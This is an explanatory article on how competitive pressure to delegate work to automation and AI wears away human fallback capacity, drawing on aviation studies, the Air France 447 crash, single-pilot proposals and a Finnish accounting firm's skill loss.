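# Competitive pressure to delegate to AI and the loss of human ability to take over

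## What fallback capacity is and how automation wears it away

Delegation to AI means handing a task or decision to an automated system that then does it by default. Firms and armed forces delegate partly because the systems are good and partly because their rivals delegate too. An organisation that holds back may lose ground on price, speed or military advantage, and this penalty is called competitive pressure. While the system works, the people who used to do the job get out of practice, or leave, or never learn it. The harm shows only when the system fails or its supplier withdraws it, and somebody has to take the work back. Some writers on AI safety have a larger worry, called gradual disempowerment. This is the hypothesis that people lose influence over their institutions step by step, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces their labour and decisions. How seriously to take it depends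 a good deal on how well people take over from machines, which engineers and psychologists have studied for more than forty years.

In the 1980s, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying over the Pacific on autopilot when one of its engines gradually failed. According to Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, the autopilot kept compensating for the lost thrust, so the pilot did not notice the failure. Once the autopilot was no longer in control, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. The controls worked, and the recovery showed that the crew could fly, but at the handover they had no idea what the autopilot had been correcting for.

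So the ability to take over has several parts, and a person can have most of them and still be in trouble. Fallback capacity is what an organisation can still do when an automated system fails or disappears. It requires:

- enough people, which for a manual method usually means more people than the automated one employs;
- current skill, meaning that those people have done the task recently enough to do it well today;
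- awareness of the situation, that is, of the state of the plant, the aircraft or the accounts at the moment of handover;
- tools and records that work without the automated system;
- authority to act, including permission to switch the system off.

A severe lack of any one of these usually leaves little fallback capacity, however strong the others are. A large, well-drilled staff can do very little without working instruments, and so can an expert who has to wait for a manager's signature. A list of names and certificates is therefore poor evidence of fallback capacity. A direct test is an AI-off drill, a rehearsal in which staff do the work with the AI system switched off and someone measures how well they do. An organisation may also keep a substitute fallback, a reserve that does not rely on human skill, such as a second vendor's model or an automatic safe stop.

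### Four ways to lose it

Radiation oncology is a good example because the work is skilled and nobody can undo a dose. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with a hospital system that had begun using an AI tool to draft radiation treatment plans, which clinicians then reviewed and adjusted. Planning got 15 percent faster and the clinicians' confidence rose. After a few months, though, some of them began saying things like "My intuition is rusting", and one specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that manual skills atrophied. Their evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked. It is therefore better evidence of what 42 professionals noticed about themselves and their workplace than of how much worse an unaided plan would be.

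Now suppose that such a tool went down for a month and the hospital's planning went badly. There are at least four possible reasons.

- The dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans, once planned without the tool and have gone stale. This is skill decay, the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of practice. A few plans from scratch every month might prevent it.
- The younger dosimetrists arrived after the tool did and have only ever corrected its drafts. This is never-skilling: newcomers fail to acquire a skill because the system does the work they would have learned on. A refresher course has nothing to refresh. They need the original apprenticeship, and they need it while somebody in the building can still teach it.
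- The hospital dismissed half its dosimetrists when planning got faster. Those who remain may be superb and fully in practice, and they still cannot get through the caseload. More training would be money wasted. The hospital has to pay for spare staff, arrange to borrow some, or decide in advance which patients go first.
- The staff are present and sharp, but the licence for the old planning software has lapsed and the past cases sit in a format that only the AI tool can open. The remedy is a maintained licence and an export of the records.

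A manager who treats all four problems as "deskilling" and orders a training day has dealt with the first and possibly none of the others. The four also differ in how easy they are to see coming. Dismissals show up in payroll records and are often intended. Kaber and Endsley observe that a wish to cut staffing has driven designs that give the computer every task it can handle. Never-skilling is much harder to spot because the work is still good. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes the mechanism in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*. Senior engineers often work faster and better with AI, but the same tools can hurt younger colleagues, who learn by working alongside experts.

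### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why this happens. It discusses process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The designer, who may regard the human operator as unreliable, tries to eliminate the operator by automating whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working.

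Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. The difference lies in judging the size and timing of adjustments finely, a skill that fades without use. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore have become a novice. When the output starts to swing, this person cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Operators also usually take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average.

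Diagnosis requires knowledge, which also fades without use. People more easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. They don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge raised what would now count as never-skilling. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, which were "riding on their skills", and later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

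Taking over also requires awareness of what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system in a hurry has no time to do this and decides on minimal information. The automatic system can make this worse by correcting for a developing fault until the fault is beyond control, as happened over the Pacific. An emergency can also take away the computer-generated displays that the operator has learned to work from.

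The operator's remaining task is to monitor the system. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log, and found that people can write numbers down without taking them in. Bainbridge calls the monitoring task impossible because the owners installed the computer to decide faster, and on more variables, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as they are made, and can at best judge whether they look acceptable.

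Bainbridge describes an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She tells the story to show how much skill matters to the people who have it. It also shows that workplace rules can deny operators the authority to run the process manually, even though fallback capacity depends on that practice.

The last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get no experience from the job. Organizations tend to spend less on training for such systems, especially when a rival has already cut its training budget.

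Bainbridge's argument rests on scattered studies and engineering sense, and her paper contains no estimate of how fast skills fade or how much practice would be enough. It also leaves open whether a system that fails less often is worth having if people handle each failure worse. It may be, provided the worst failures are bearable. Bainbridge still saw ways to reduce the problem. She proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator where that suggestion seemed "laughable".

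### Why people stop checking

Bainbridge asserted that operators will not properly watch a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency, meaning that people check a system less because it has usually been right. The first experiment to isolate it came about a decade later. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in detail.

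Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulation with three tasks running at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps. The computer did the third task, which was watching four gauges for abnormal readings. The gauges malfunctioned sixteen times in every ten-minute block. The computer caught and fixed most of these malfunctions, and the person had ten seconds to catch each one it missed. All the participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

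The researchers varied whether the automation's reliability stayed constant. In the constant group, the automation caught fourteen of the sixteen malfunctions in every block (87.5 percent) for half of the people and nine of sixteen (56.25 percent) for the other half. In the variable group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, people in the variable group were catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions the automation missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low.

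Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People monitoring a machine that steadily missed seven faults in sixteen were about as inattentive as those monitoring one that steadily missed two. When the researchers shut the automation off for the final twenty minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the other group. Both groups had been similarly good at the task by hand, so the deficit was in attention and the skill was presumably intact.

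*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal article that followed, reports two experiments with 40 people in all. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation was steady or changeable. They lapsed only when they had other work to do, and then after about twenty minutes. This could be seen as a sensible use of limited attention, but people in automated workplaces normally do have other work, since freeing them for it is a large part of why anyone delegates.

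These were short laboratory sessions with a machine far less reliable than an autopilot. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the effect would persist at 99 percent reliability and above, but their data could not settle the question. In a companion experiment, people alternated ten minutes of manual control, ten of automation and ten more of manual control, and the researchers found no lasting harm to performance when manual control resumed. Attention declines within minutes, but short spells of delegation do not seem to damage manual skill, which evidently takes longer to fade.

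Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found that complacency affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias, which is following a system's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a bad recommendation.

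"Cannot be prevented" is a strong claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favourably. Designers can change how much effort a correction takes, which telling people to be careful does not do.

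People also miss errors made by current AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each did six small programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained a defect that passed the available checks but broke one of the requirements. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, but experience with AI agents did not help. People who caught a defect had spent 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for people who missed one, and that difference will matter to a firm competing on speed.

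The same study provides tentative evidence that vigilance may fade quickly after an agent visibly fails. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those eleven tasks came from six people, and across the whole study the detection rate was about the same before a visible failure (39 percent) as after one (40 percent), so a larger experiment is needed to test the pattern.

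### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem refers to the effects on people of being removed from direct, real-time control by automation. Kaber and Endsley list four: failing to notice changes, trusting the computer too much, losing track of the state of the system, and losing manual skill. The first three can appear within one shift, while the loss of skill builds up over a career. They compound each other in an emergency, when a person notices the problem late, does not know what needs correcting, and may have forgotten how to correct it. Kaber and Endsley cite several accidents, including the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which only one person on board survived. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly for take-off and had not checked them, relying instead on an automatic warning that failed to sound.

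People can stay involved in a task without doing all of it themselves. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students clear moving targets from a screen under ten divisions of labour with a computer. The students cleared the most targets when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out, and missed the most when they worked entirely by hand. They cleared fewer when they devised strategies jointly with the computer than when they devised them alone. A simple task with students is not enough to determine how a hospital should organise its work, but the results suggest that how much to automate and which part to automate are separate decisions, and that the second matters a good deal for whether anyone can step back in.

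### When losing a skill does no harm

Losing a skill usually doesn't make anyone less safe. Communications of the ACM mentions the archers whom gunpowder put out of work and the scribes whom the printing press replaced, and nobody keeps a reserve of either. A skill is obsolete when nobody would go back to it even if the machine broke. The owner of a broken printing press repairs it or finds another press instead of hiring a scribe. It isn't enough for the machine to do the job better, since an autopilot may hold altitude better than a pilot does, and the aircraft still needs the pilot when the autopilot disconnects.

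A skill may also be safe to lose when the failure can wait for repair. Passengers in a lift stuck between floors can wait for a mechanic, and the lost skills of a lift operator would be of little use to them. Bainbridge argues that an industrial plant should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, which leaves little need for manual takeover.

But waiting for a repair works only if somebody notices the failure and somebody can fix it. A payroll system that stops on Friday can wait until Monday. If it instead keeps running and underpays people by two percent, nobody has a reason to call for help, and the experiments on complacency suggest that the person assigned to check may well miss the error. This is why Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. Once somebody notices the failure, fallback capacity depends on the repairers rather than the users, and the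 repairers may have delegated their own work in the meantime.

At the other extreme, some failures happen too fast for any human to handle. Some faults in a pressurised water reactor develop within seconds and require a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge says that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Erosion of operators' skill makes no difference to such failures, because even a skilled operator could not respond in time.

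Human fallback capacity matters most between these extremes, where people cannot stop the process but have minutes or hours to act. Practised responses can give the operator more time, provided that the operator rehearses them often on a realistic simulator. Bainbridge gives the example of an aircraft in the air, which someone must stabilise because nobody can shut it down.

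## Airline pilots and flying by hand

Airline crews usually take off by hand, switch on the autopilot soon afterwards and switch it off shortly before landing. Pilots on average steer by hand for only a small part of their flying time, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US airline safety regulator.

Pilots have good reasons to delegate much of a flight to automation. A flight management computer calculates an economical speed and altitude, and the autopilot and autothrottle hold them for hours more steadily than a tired person would, which saves fuel. Crowded airspace also requires precision. Above 29,000 feet, where jets may pass only 1,000 feet above one another, an aircraft must carry equipment that holds its altitude automatically. Some airlines also tell crews to use automation as much as possible,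 a policy the FAA warns can weaken manual flying skills.

This leaves pilots little practice. The sixteen Boeing 747 pilots in the study described next had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. At nine hours a flight, that is about seventy flights, so two pilots taking turns landing would each have made about thirty-five landings. Long flights often carry one or two extra pilots so that the crew can sleep, which leaves each pilot fewer landings.

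### What 747 pilots had kept and lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested sixteen working airline pilots for about five hours in a 747 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. A second 747 pilot sat beside each one and did routine tasks on request, but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

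The researchers first tested handling by switching off the autopilot, and then also the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control inputs to make. Without either, a pilot has to scan the basic instruments and work out the inputs. Only two of the sixteen pilots said they ever practised this, yet most did it well. During the arrival, they did not make significantly more course, speed or height errors than with the autopilot on. They did worse in the missed approach, a busy phase in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in this phase without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it.

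The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. All sixteen had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it.

| Task without the automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Holding the assigned course on arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Holding the assigned speed on arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
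| Recognising the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude on approach | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after a missed approach | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a navigation error. The pilots remembered how to work the beacon equipment but made mistakes in keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. In Inside Science, Casner called building and updating a mental picture of the flight "flat-out intellectual work".

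Finally, the researchers made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that normally alert pilots to a failure. When the altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but only 69 percent compared it with the other altimeters, and 75 percent followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings went wrong together, fifteen of the sixteen pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half of them set off the warning at least four times before they solved the problem, and one set it off thirteen times.

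So the pilots had kept their hand-eye skills but not their thinking skills. Casner and colleagues note that a 1971 study found the same split in pilots who had not flown for four months. But their own study did not measure how well the sixteen pilots navigated when they were young, so the decay is an inference from the contrast between skills and from what the pilots remembered of their training.

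The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. Pilots may keep their navigation skills by following along while the computer works and lose them by daydreaming, or weaker navigators may be more prone to daydream. Casner and colleagues favour the first explanation, but they doubt that anyone can train people to watch a reliable machine more closely, and research on complacency supports that doubt.

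A pilot who occasionally switches off the autopilot and follows the flight director, as eleven of the sixteen did, is therefore mostly practising the skill that lasts best. Practice would help more if pilots navigated without the computer and diagnosed faults they had not been told to expect. Surprise seems to matter, because the seven pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar faults. They add that ordinary computer-based simulators may be enough to maintain thinking skills, which would make practice fairly cheap. They also warn that handling skills last only in pilots who first learned them thoroughly. If flight schools taught less hand flying, the results might no longer hold.

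### Air France 447

An airliner had already lost all its airspeed readings at once. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from its cruising height of 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes (Flight Safety Foundation, 2012), killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders two years later, and French investigators published their reconstruction in the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

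- **2:02.** The captain goes to rest and leaves two copilots at the controls.
- **2:10:05.** Ice crystals block the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagree and the autopilot disconnects. The flight controls drop into a backup mode, called alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. One copilot takes over by hand and pulls the nose up, and the aircraft climbs steeply. A stall warning sounds briefly.
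- **2:10:16.** The other copilot announces that they have lost the speeds. Soon afterwards he tells his colleague to go back down, and the colleague lowers the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.
- **2:10:51.** The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The copilot at the controls applies full thrust and goes on pulling back. The aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet and begins to fall.
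- **2:11:43.** The captain returns. At about the same moment the measured airspeed becomes so low that the computers reject it as invalid, and the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is deep in a stall and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
- **Soon after 2:12.** The copilot lowers the nose for a while. The airspeed readings become valid again, and the stall warning comes back on.
- **2:14:28.** The recording ends.

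The ice cleared within about a minute. The aircraft was undamaged, and for a while afterward the crew still had enough height to recover it.

Poor handling was part of the cause of the Air France 447 crash. The BEA's list of causes, as reported in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". But the copilots probably had not lost the skill they needed, because the investigators found that neither had ever trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the air is thin and small inputs have large effects, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. This looks more like never-skilling than skill decay, and an hour of hand flying each month on the approach to Paris would not have fixed it.

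The crew's confusion contributed at least as much to the crash. The standard response to unreliable airspeed is to set a known pitch and thrust and wait, but the crew never began it. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never mentioned the stall warning or the shaking that accompanies an approaching stall.

The cockpit's design added to the confusion. The stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst and sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, so a confused pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The flight director disappeared and reappeared, and at times it indicated that the nose should go up. The aircraft had no display of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which would have shown the stall directly. The probes were also a known weakness. According to AVweb, Airbus and Air France had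 begun replacing them two days before the crash, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had confirmed that the failure was severe but had not made the replacement compulsory.

In the same kind of failure, fourteen of Casner's sixteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning. Their 747 shook the control column, which is hard to mistake for anything else, and people in a simulator expect trouble. Even so, the comparison suggests that many airline pilots still knew how to recover from a stall but were weaker at working out what was happening.

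### More hand flying, by advice and by rule

The FAA sent airlines safety notices in 2013 and 2017 urging them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The Flight Safety Foundation's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* reports that the FAA followed these with the 2022 guidance because loss of control in flight was still among the leading causes of accidents. The FAA now recommends that pilots at least periodically fly a whole departure and arrival by hand, and potentially a whole flight, with the captain deciding when it is safe. It also wants airlines to give relief pilots on long flights regular time at the controls.

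All of this is advice. The binding requirements are for simulator training, where US airlines must teach pilots to fly by hand through unreliable airspeed readings, slow flight, a stall, an upset (an extreme and unintended attitude) and a bounced landing, as well as ordinary departures and arrivals. The Air France copilots had never done the unreliable-airspeed exercise at high altitude.

The FAA now holds much the same view as Casner and colleagues. It notes that accident reports show a pattern of pilots making manual errors in abnormal situations because of weak thinking skills, and that familiar, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's real ability. It suggests better exercises, for example a visual approach flown by hand from twenty miles out, without a flight director, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control.

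It is unclear whether the advice and the rules have restored any skill. The obvious test would be to repeat Casner's experiment with pilots who have had the newer training. The accident record is a poor substitute because crashes are too rare and too many other things have changed. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. That is sensible, but an airline that does not know how much practice is enough can comply by encouraging an unspecified amount.

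The FAA still lists the 2022 guidance as active. AVweb reports that the FAA and EASA have agreed to speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck technology. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet answered the public comments on the proposal.

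### If automation makes flying safer anyway

Fatal airline accidents are far rarer per flight than they were in the 1970s, and over the same decades pilots handed most of their flying to machines. One could conclude that the benefits of automation outweigh the loss of manual skill, or even that the loss hardly matters.

A hypothetical example shows how this could be true. Suppose automation makes emergencies that require hand flying ten times rarer, but crews who are out of practice are three times as likely to mishandle one. Accidents of this kind would still fall by 70 percent, so banning the autopilot to keep pilots in practice would be a mistake. But two thirds of the remaining accidents would be due to lack of practice, and some hours in a simulator might prevent many of them without giving up any of the benefit of automation.

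It is also hard to say how much of the real improvement came from automation, because over the same period engines became more reliable, weather radar improved, and airlines trained copilots to challenge their captains. Some of the most valuable devices, such as the alarm that sounds when an aircraft is about to hit high ground, leave the flying to the pilot, so they don't reduce the pilot's practice. The safety record strongly supports having automation in the cockpit, but it gives much less support for removing people, because crews of at least two pilots achieved it.

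### One pilot in the cockpit

The aircraft manufacturers Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, between 2019 and 2022 to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, according to Travel Tomorrow. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. The council that represents planemakers worldwide also urged ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, to draw up a roadmap for such flights, Fortune (2022) reported. In early 2023, EASA ruled out airliners with a single pilot for the whole flight by 2030 but was considering solo cruising from as early as 2027, according to Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030*.

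The commercial attraction is that two pilots taking turns to sleep might be able to fly a long route that now needs three or four. But in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study commissioned by EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) did not expect savings under Europe's present limits on pilots' working hours. Airlines would have to pay for new cockpit systems and training, and would probably see a return only if regulators also allowed longer duty periods.

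Rutten and colleagues used interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments to examine what happens when one pilot is alone at the controls for about two and a half hours. A pilot woken in an emergency may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, and many of the pilots in the simulator found it unrealistic to sit and wait for their heads to clear. A pilot in the next seat notices a colleague's incapacitation after about 90 seconds on average, and can pick up subtle signs, such as odd inputs or a change in skin colour, better than existing sensors can. The pilot flying alone also cannot leave the seat, even to go to the toilet.

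The solo pilot also has nobody to check their work. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, a mistake that good hand flying would not have prevented. It was corrected only after the resting pilot came back and the two reviewed the decision together.

EASA concluded in 2025 that nobody could adequately demonstrate that solo cruising in present cockpits was as safe as flying with two pilots. It did not conclude that solo cruising was dangerous. Manufacturers had not shown the researchers details of all their planned systems, and better systems might change the conclusion. EASA requires the technology to be proven first in cockpits with two pilots. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030.

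The proposal has not been abandoned. ALPA, the main US pilots' union, wrote in *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) that the underlying pressure had not ended. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign. Its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes the plan as cost-cutting that some airlines support. The unions want to protect jobs as well as passengers, but their position on the safety evidence is close to EASA's.

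The FAA has faced similar pressure over much smaller aircraft. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions. Within a month, the head of the agency voiced support for finding another way to allow single-pilot flights, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026).

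As long as every airline must follow the two-pilot rule, none can undercut its rivals by leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. No similar rule protects hand flying on ordinary flights. An airline that gives its pilots more hand-flying practice than the simulator rules require takes on a cost that its competitors can avoid.

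## An accounting firm that switched off its software

A Finnish accounting firm let software keep its clients' fixed-asset records for years, and learned how much its accountants had forgotten only after it switched the software off. Unlike airline pilots, who must regularly show in a simulator that they can still fly by hand, the accountants did not have to show that they could work without the software. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by the same team, added more interviews and a model of how the skill disappeared. The team calls the firm AccComp and gives its employees invented names.

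Fixed assets are machines, buildings, vehicles and other things that a company keeps for years. Accountants spread the cost of each one over its useful life, which is called depreciation. In Finland, a company's accounts and its tax return may depreciate the same asset differently. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts write off €10,000 a year, while its tax return writes off a quarter of the remaining value each year, or €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years, the tax return has written off €23,750 more than the accounts. Someone has to record this difference for every asset and carry it forward, or the books stop matching and the error becomes very hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance on which figure belongs where, so accountants mostly learn by doing it.

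Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought specialised software. An accountant typed in an asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated both sets of figures and filled in the tax form. It also prepared answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask, and its maker updated it whenever the law changed. Rinta-Kahila (2024) points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI* that the software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. The accountants relied on it for seven years according to the 2023 study, or for more than a decade according to the 2018 one.

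### What the accountants could no longer do

In 2015, AccComp's senior managers decided to run everything on one standard accounting system. It had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants would have to do that work in Excel. Managers thought a fixed-asset accountant "should be able to do this", Rinta-Kahila said in Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*.

The accountants asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not list everything the old one had been doing. The project left out a function that people had described as a "luxury feature", which allocated the differences between book and tax depreciation (the €23,750 in the example). Amy, one of the accountants, said they had not known that the software did this or that anyone needed to do it.

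They also could not always carry out the steps they did know about, such as calculating depreciation in unusual cases or finding the right figures for a tax report. When the head of the unit asked one accountant where some numbers in a report came from, the accountant said they came from the software. The one accountant whose job was to keep up with the fixed-asset rules disliked the decision to drop the software and soon left the firm.

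Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not add up. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that two years of depreciation differences were missing because nobody had allocated them. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from the maker of the discarded software, who reconstructed the missing amounts in Excel and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

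AccComp then began relearning the work. The old software still opened offline for longstanding clients, so the accountants compared its past results with their own to work out its rules. They read its manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. The firm ran workshops on example cases, sent people on courses at the chamber of commerce and made attendance compulsory. The accountants also wrote their own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision, their skills were clearly improving. One accountant who had previously done mostly ordinary bookkeeping was by then spending most of her time on fixed assets.

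Sue had long experience with fixed assets before the firm installed the software, so she had to relearn skills that had decayed (skill decay). Amy joined at about the time it was installed and had never learned the harder parts by hand, so she had to learn them for the first time (never-skilling).

### What the interviews can support

The researchers found the case by accident. They were interviewing accountants about automation in general when one mentioned the withdrawn software "in a side sentence", Penttinen recalled in an interview (Athow, 2025, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*). They held 25 interviews between 2016 and 2020, about 25 hours in all. Thirteen of the sixteen interviewees worked at AccComp, two at the software company and one at the national association of accounting firms.

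Only four of those sixteen had lost the skill themselves. They described the loss from memory, after it had embarrassed them, and nobody had tested them before, during or after the years with the software. The account of what they failed to do is still fairly solid, because clients and tax officials found the errors independently. The evidence for the "clear upward trend" in their skills by 2017 is weaker, because it comes from the interviews.

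A single case cannot show how often this happens. The researchers studied AccComp because something had gone wrong there, and researchers have little reason to write about a firm that drops its software without trouble. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest comparing firms that kept the same software with similar firms that dropped it, which would help. The effects of lost skill are also hard to separate from AccComp's other problems. The new system lacked the right tools, the workload rose sharply and the best-informed person had left. Even a fully skilled team would probably have found the change painful, but it would have known that the allocations were missing.

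### How the skill disappeared

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained the loss with a causal-loop model, a diagram whose arrows show whether a change in one thing raises or lowers another. They adapted it from a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden".

The model starts with a burdensome task. People can lighten it by doing it attentively, because they become more skilled and the work gets easier, though this takes time. They can also hand it to software, which lightens it at once. Firms can do some of both. The trouble is that relying on the software makes people complacent, and complacency weakens three habits that keep a skill alive:

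- **Activity awareness** is knowing what steps the work involves and what the software is doing. AccComp's software had a help key that showed its reasoning, but the accountants rarely pressed it.
- **Competence maintenance** is keeping up with the subject, in this case tax law. Amy often stopped listening in training sessions, because the software already took account of whatever had changed.
- **Output assessment** is checking the results. The accountants sent reports to the tax agency without examining them. When officials had questions, Mary, another accountant, pasted in the answers that the software supplied.

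In the individual vicious circle, people lose skill as these habits weaken. The task then becomes harder to do by hand, so they rely on the software even more.

A second vicious circle involves management. Relying on the software frees staff for other work, and the firm performs better. Managers see no harm, become complacent too and stop insisting on training. At AccComp, they had appointed one "key user" to attend outside courses and pass on the knowledge. They encouraged other staff to attend but didn't require it, and never assessed their fixed-asset skills. This left much of the firm's knowledge with one employee, who could resign.

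The hypothetical machine shows how the two circles work together. An accountant who calculates its depreciation by hand has to know about the tax gap because she records it herself. Once the software does the calculation, she enters a price and a method and receives a finished form. The tax office accepts the form, so she checks the next one less carefully. Her manager sees an accurate report, delivered on time, and does not press her to attend this year's course. A few years later, she would have to look up several rules before she could calculate the gap herself, while the software can do it immediately. She therefore has good reason to use the software again, and each time she does, the manual calculation becomes a little harder for her.

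Other factors in the model speed up or slow down this process. Complicated laws and clients with many assets add to the burden, which makes software more attractive. The software's reliability and ability to handle difficult cases also encourage reliance. Professional standards slow the process if they lead a firm to enforce training. The software's explanations could have taught the accountants how it worked, but they also reassured people who never read them. Adding explanations to an AI system may therefore do little to preserve skill unless somebody has to use them.

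The arrows in the model have no numbers attached, so it cannot be used to predict how fast a skill will fade or how much training would preserve it. The researchers presented the model to two people at each of two other accounting firms, who found it clear and recognised the problem. This is only mild support, because the researchers had picked people interested in skill erosion and sent them a summary of the model beforehand.

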